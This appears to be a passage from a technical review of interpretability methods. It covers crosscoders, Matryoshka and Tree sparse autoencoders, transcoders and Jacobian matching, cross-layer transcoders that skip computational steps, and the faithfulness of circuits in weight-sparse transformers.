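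The lasso's shrinkage can make a latent look chat-only even when the base model also represents its concept. Suppose that a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and that nothing else interferes. Minimising the squared error plus a lasso penalty of weight λ subtracts λ/2 from each strength. At λ = 0.2, the concept's strength falls to 0.9 in the chat model and to exactly zero in the base model.

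A crosscoder may also learn separate chat-only and base-only latents for a concept that is equally strong in both models, because the L1 penalty doesn't favor a single shared latent. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ when its activity is 1. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire on the same inputs, with the same activity and direction length, have a penalty of λ each, so the total is also 2λ.

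Minder and colleagues check each latent by measuring how well its activity explains the activations of each model. A truly chat-only latent should explain nothing in the base model. On the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, they found that the standard crosscoder had many false chat-only latents and a BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer. BatchTopK doesn't shrink activities, and it counts the separate pair as two active latents instead of one. Like any SAE, it still needs a suitable L0.

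### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are the best-tested remedy for absorption. Bussmann and colleagues order the latents and train several nested dictionaries together. The smallest has to reconstruct the activation by itself, the next uses the same latents plus some more, and so on. Training minimises the sum of their errors:

Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖²

where âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

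The parent and child from the first toy model show why this works and what its drawback is. Suppose the smallest dictionary has only one latent.

| The single latent in the smallest dictionary | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Direction u₁, active whenever the parent is | 0.05 |
| Direction u₁, silent when the child is present | 0.10 |
| Direction u₁ + 0.2u₂, active whenever the parent is | 0.04 |

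Absorption doubles the error because the smallest dictionary has no child latent to fill the gap, but hedging reduces the error. A small dictionary is a narrow SAE, so, as Chanin and colleagues (2025) point out, Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging. The protection against absorption also depends on the parent and child being in different levels. If both are in the smallest dictionary, the usual incentive to absorb remains.

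Bussmann and colleagues tested the method at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents in five levels, the smallest with 2,048. The table compares it with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and both have 40 active latents on average.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to represent each letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

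Training took about 50% longer. The loss of two percentage points in variance is small. We would expect some loss from a dictionary that resists merging, because the true dictionary had a larger error than the merged one in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model.

Matryoshka's advantage is less clear elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs and found that absorption got worse with width for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Raising L0 reduced absorption, and above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the others. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that L0 should be about 200, Matryoshka's clearest gains come at settings that are too sparse. On a test of removing spurious correlations, such as the one between gender and profession, Matryoshka did better on Gemma-2-2B but not on the smaller Pythia-160M. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of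 Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

Chanin and colleagues (2025) try to balance absorption and hedging by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the objective. Absorption makes the parent's encoder respond negatively to the child and hedging makes it respond positively, so the right weight could cancel the two effects. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, they multiplied the weight by a constant at each step from the largest dictionary to the smallest. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the smallest of five dictionaries a weight of 0.32, beat both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, concept splitting, and a test of whether ablating one concept leaves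 others unchanged. Higher multipliers did better on the test of removing spurious correlations, but the researchers don't know why. They also show that a single weight can't always balance every parent and child.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each latent a parent and allows it to fire only when its parent does. For example, a latent for "short" placed under one for "starts with S" could fire only when the "starts with S" latent also fired, which rules out full absorption between them. The training objective sums the errors of nested reconstructions, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Because a latent under a rarely active parent may never fire, training periodically moves inactive latents to parents with larger errors.

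Cao and colleagues report that with 80 active latents, the Tree SAE matches or beats TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, splitting and the language model's loss. However, the nested objective puts the same pressure on the upper levels to hedge. A tree also allows each latent only one parent, but a latent for "short" belongs under both "starts with S" and "adjective". If the SAE places it under "adjective", the tree doesn't prevent it from absorbing the "starts with S" feature.

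Latents that fire together don't always form a meaningful hierarchy. In one Tree SAE, a latent for political words such as "Republican" fired only when a latent for times and dates was active, because the time-and-date latent also fired weakly and spuriously on those words. Another latent had no apparent meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, so it appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents.

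They therefore also require both latents' directions to align with the direction that best separates the child's inputs from all others, as found by a linear probe. This excluded the political latent, but it may also reward hedging. In the toy model with orthogonal features, such a probe would rely mainly on u₂. A parent latent that had blended in some of the child would therefore score higher than a correct one, whose direction, u₁, would score close to zero.

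## Sparse replacements for a network's computation

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the network computes the next layer's activations from them. In a transformer, much of that computation happens in the MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to imitate it. Training is the same as for an SAE with an L1 penalty, except that the target is the MLP's output. If latent i has activity zᵢ, its direct effect on latent j in a later layer is

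zᵢ × (decoder direction of i · encoder direction of j)

The second factor is the same for every input, so researchers can read it from the weights. Connections between SAE latents through the original MLP change with the input.

Transcoder latents are also easy to interpret. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports that transcoder latents are significantly more interpretable than SAE latents. But a latent that is easy to interpret can still belong to a mechanism that the network doesn't have.

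Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this problem mechanistic unfaithfulness and compares it to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list. Olah thinks an awkward description of activations makes the computation hard to follow but doesn't mislead. That is a little generous to SAEs, since absorption can mislead too, but explaining a layer with a transcoder implies a stronger claim, that certain inputs cause certain outputs. This claim can be wrong even if the transcoder matches the layer on all the transcoder's training data, and the two may then behave differently on other inputs.

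A transcoder's computation can diverge only so far from the network's, because the transcoder replaces one layer at a time and has to match the network's true activations after each. Similarly, a sorting program would have little freedom to work differently from another if its memory had to match the other's after every step.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, which takes two ReLU units per input:

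|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each xᵢ is usually zero and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer easily finds the two-unit solution.

Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an additional latent, which adds

p · ReLU(λ′ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ′ and b are numbers set in training. It fires on p and outputs p. The latents for the first three inputs also changed, so that they no longer fired on p. The original layer treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer had not.

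Memorising p reduces the number of active latents on that input from three to one. If p makes up a fraction r of the data and each active latent adds a penalty of λ, memorising p lowers the average penalty by 2λr. Olah says this kind of false memory can form only if the data contain a repeated point and the objective penalises active latents. In his experiments, the product of the repetition rate and the penalty strength determined whether such latents formed, as 2λr would suggest.

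For the same reason, SAEs merge features that fire together. The lasso theorems don't cover this case, because the transcoder learns its latents instead of choosing from a fixed list, but the result is still a proxy in the same sense as before. With λ′ = 1 and b = 2, the memorising latent outputs 1 in each of the first three positions at p. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the layer's output changes to (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent's changes to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), so the second output depends on x₁ in the transcoder but not in the layer.

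### Comparing derivatives

The false dependency is visible in the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal for the first three inputs and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising latent fills all nine of those entries with the same number. Olah therefore adds a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

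‖J_MLP − J_TC‖² = average of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

The average is over random vectors v whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Computing both full tables would take a great deal of computation, but estimating with a few random vectors takes little. This method, called Jacobian matching, removed the memorising latent in the toy model, though the latents for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted.

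A transcoder can exploit an L1 penalty by using latents with large weights and very negative biases. These latents are barely active, so they add little to the penalty, but they contribute a lot to the Jacobian. Olah used a penalty closer to L0, which reduced the problem. Real networks also have a problem that the toy model doesn't. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian contains one large effect and about nine small ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. A good transcoder should leave out the small effects, so matching the Jacobian perfectly isn't the right goal.

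Olah describes the note as very preliminary. The example shows that the problem can occur, but it is still unknown whether Jacobian matching would fix it in a language model.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

In many networks, several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, and ordinary transcoders represent it again in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this repetition by letting each latent write to its own layer and every later one, but this also allows it to leave out intermediate steps in the network's computation.

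A small hand-built network shows how. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. A cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer, trained on all 16 inputs, reproduces both layers perfectly. But with a strong enough sparsity penalty, it never activates a second-layer latent. Eight first-layer latents act as a lookup table and write the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer recover the second step correctly.

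The shortcut can be right about every output. The sum of four terms, one for each choice of signs,

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

equals the network's answer for all inputs between −1 and 1, not just for the 16 used in training. Testing unusual inputs in that range would therefore reveal nothing. An intervention does. If someone sets e, f, g and h to zero and leaves the inputs alone, the network's answer is always 0, whereas the one-step circuit still gives its original answer.

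The sparsity penalty encourages this rewriting because an active latent can write to more layers with little or no increase in the penalty. When both pairs differ, the two-step account uses three active units, while a single first-layer latent can supply all three results. L0 and TopK constraints limit only the number of active latents, so they don't penalize the additional writing. Some L1 versions multiply a latent's activity by the length of all its decoder directions joined into one vector. If a latent writes with length 1 to each of N layers, its activity is then multiplied by √N, compared with a total of N for separate latents with the same activity. For nine layers, that is 3 instead of 9.

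Some evidence suggests that this happens in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer circuits came from the first two layers. We would expect some of this concentration in early layers even from a faithful cross-layer transcoder, since it represents a persistent feature only where it first appears.

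In a more informative case, Gemma-2-2B is almost certain that "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. Separate transcoders have latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in many kinds of text, and making these latents negative changes the prediction to "selling". The same change has a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer circuit has no counterpart to these latents and looks like pure memorisation. The intervention is good evidence that the model uses the verb direction. However, nobody knows the complete mechanism, and part of the prediction may well be memorised.

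One remedy is to penalize the decoder length in each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs a penalty of 9. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this had little effect on how active latents were spread across layers, and it can't help when the constraint depends only on the number of active latents. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training but could still hide steps within that range. A term that ties latents to the activity of real neurons would address the problem more directly. None of these remedies has been tested systematically.

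### A language model with known units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small five-layer language model on simple children's stories. The model's true units are known, so they could compare learned latents with them directly. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any position, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known directions, one for each active neuron.

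They trained SAEs and transcoders on the middle layer with 8,192 latents each, enough for either to represent every neuron in principle. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest learned direction. The true number of active neurons is eight.

| Constraint on active latents | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.464 | 0.709 |
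| TopK, 4 active | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active on average | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.365 | 0.559 |

Transcoders outperformed SAEs in all five settings, and results varied very little between training runs. They also had a lower reconstruction error each time, even though an SAE receives the activation it has to reproduce. Korznikov and colleagues argue that having to imitate the MLP's behaviour on many inputs rules out solutions that are geometrically convenient but wrong. The MLP's input also contains information about which neurons should fire, whereas an SAE has to infer this from their combined output.

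This is the best evidence that imitating a computation can reveal more than describing its result. But recovery was far from complete, since a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°. With this many latents in 256 dimensions, the closest of a set of random directions would have a cosine of about 0.24. The standard transcoder's error was only about 1% of the output's squared length, so a transcoder can imitate a layer almost perfectly with latents that are only roughly right. The comparison also favours transcoders somewhat, because the MLP has nearly the same form as a transcoder. Transcoders kept their advantage when the number of active latents was wrong, but an ordinary MLP, where most neurons can be active at once, would be a harder test.

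### Latents that copy neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared 13 published transcoders for ordinary Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the models' own neurons. They looked for latents whose encoder and decoder both closely match the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. These latents are a minority of each dictionary but account for about half of all latent activity in late layers.

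They then flattened the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP into vectors and measured their cosine similarity. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3. The neuron-like latents alone scored just as high, while the others together scored only about 0.05. Part of this difference is automatic, because a latent that copies a neuron also copies that neuron's contribution to the Jacobian. The low score for the others is more worrying, although Olah points out that the MLP's Jacobian is blurred because features share neurons.

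Retraining with a different random seed gave similar results. In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron-like. A dictionary of a million latents had only 22,000 such matches. In one of the two training setups, many of the other latents stayed close to their random starting values.

A good imitation of a layer's output can therefore include a lot that has little effect on the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by keeping only the MLP's most active neurons and training a linear correction to their output. This reconstructed the layer less accurately than a transcoder but changed the model's predictions less. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they used the neurons to trace circuits.

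Transcoders still represent some things that single neurons don't. For word pairs, such as common two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired on the right pair 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Transcoder latents combine a few neurons into a detector specific to red, but it is uncertain whether the model itself uses that combination. In two small cross-layer transcoders, the latents that wrote most to later layers matched neurons least, which fits the concern about skipped steps, though these results are more preliminary.

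### Training a network with few weights

A different approach is to make the network itself sparse, so that it needs no replacement. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. Draye and colleagues removed attention links from trained models, but Gao and colleagues use an L0 constraint, which limits the number of nonzero weights in every matrix, from the start of training. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

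They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they learn a mask of zeros and ones over the model's nodes, which are individual neurons and the channels through which layers read, write and pass on information. A node with a mask value of zero is fixed at its average value over ordinary text. They train the mask to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. The final mask must reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

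Circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same loss in an ordinary model of similar overall ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks, both single and double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

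Gao and colleagues checked each kind of circuit in two ways. The circuit still did the task when they fixed everything else at its average, and the model did the task badly when they removed only the circuit. The second check matters because a model can have backup parts that do the same task without the circuit. In Korznikov and colleagues' model, three neurons are enough to reproduce 96% of the probability of the word "mirror" in one sentence, but removing those three still leaves 90% of it.

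A third kind of check is more convincing because it uses the whole model. The circuit that predicts how many brackets close a list averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far. If the model works this way, a very long nested list should dilute the signal, and unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should inflate it. Both inputs caused errors in the unpruned model, and the long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

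Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary models, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the most capable systems. They also tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by learning maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change into the ordinary model, its output shifted towards the other mark. This shows that the ordinary model uses a similar signal, but not that the two models have the same circuit.

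### Circuits that the model doesn't use

Pruning searches for a set of nodes that does the task, but these may not be the nodes the model uses for it. A replication with small models trained on simple English stories confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third, but it also found several kinds of unfaithful circuit.

Pruning found circuits of about ten nodes for the task of completing a sentence such as "when Rita left," with "she" or "he". The experimenter then changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. There is no reason for the model to have learned this rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

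Circuits for the real tasks could also work differently from the model. In the intact model, an attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name. In one pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word, but the circuit still produces the right answer because the only signals left for the head to copy come from names. Other nodes changed roles, including one that was positive for male names in the intact model but negative for female names after pruning.

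The clearest failure involves a proxy. In prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right continuation is "him", because the pronoun refers to the first person. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so the opposite of the second person's gender predicted the answer equally well, and a small circuit using this wrong rule could reach the target loss. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached that loss. On new prompts where both people had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability, while the intact model gave it 81% on average.

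Gao and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They argue that fixing nodes at their averages puts the model in unusual states, which should harm its performance much more often than help it. That is probably true of a randomly chosen mask, but pruning searches for masks that help, and they tune the pruning with 256 runs for each combination of model and task. They also concede that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other inputs instead of averages.

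The replication doesn't refute their results either. It set removed nodes to zero, which usually gives smaller circuits than setting them to their average values and may give less faithful ones. A circuit for the nonsense rule needed three times as many nodes as one for the real rule, so size does tell us something about what the model has learned. Finding an accidental circuit for one task also doesn't show that the circuit for another is accidental. The predictions about long lists are hard to explain if the bracket circuit is just a product of the search.

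The circuits may be small partly because of the normalisation step before the output, which rescales activations to a standard size. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so this step amplifies whatever remains, and a few weak contributions can then determine the answer. Fixing the scale at its value in the intact model led to much larger circuits. It improved performance on the same-gender prompts for one model and worsened it for another. Another suggestion is to remove random or deliberately chosen subsets of the other nodes, so that a circuit can't rely on one particular combination of removals whose effects cancel.

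### Does a circuit belong to its task?

We may still learn little about the task from a circuit that passes both removal tests. Li and Subramani measured two further properties of circuits in five ordinary language models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of the task, and specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. They built each example's circuit from the 10% of parts with the highest estimated effects, rather than using a sparsity penalty or pruning. The table gives results with EAP-ig.

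| Parts of the circuit | Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples | Additional accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large parts overlapped substantially between tasks, even unrelated ones. In one Llama model, all six tasks shared 17 parts, and 14 of these were whole MLPs, which presumably do work that any task needs. Neuron circuits were much more specific to each task but varied greatly between examples. A model may well use different neurons to add different numbers, so this variation isn't necessarily a fault of the method, but it does make one short list of neurons a poor description of how the model does the task in general. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE latents were about as specific as neuron circuits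 and only slightly more consistent between examples.

Gao and colleagues use one mask for all examples of a task, so their method selects only for nodes that work across the whole set. A prompt that requires different nodes either makes the circuit larger or adds to the loss, and a circuit can fail on some prompts and still meet the target loss of 0.15. They also haven't reported how much removing one task's circuit harms the others. Weight-sparse models may do better than ordinary ones on both measures, but showing this would require the same tests.
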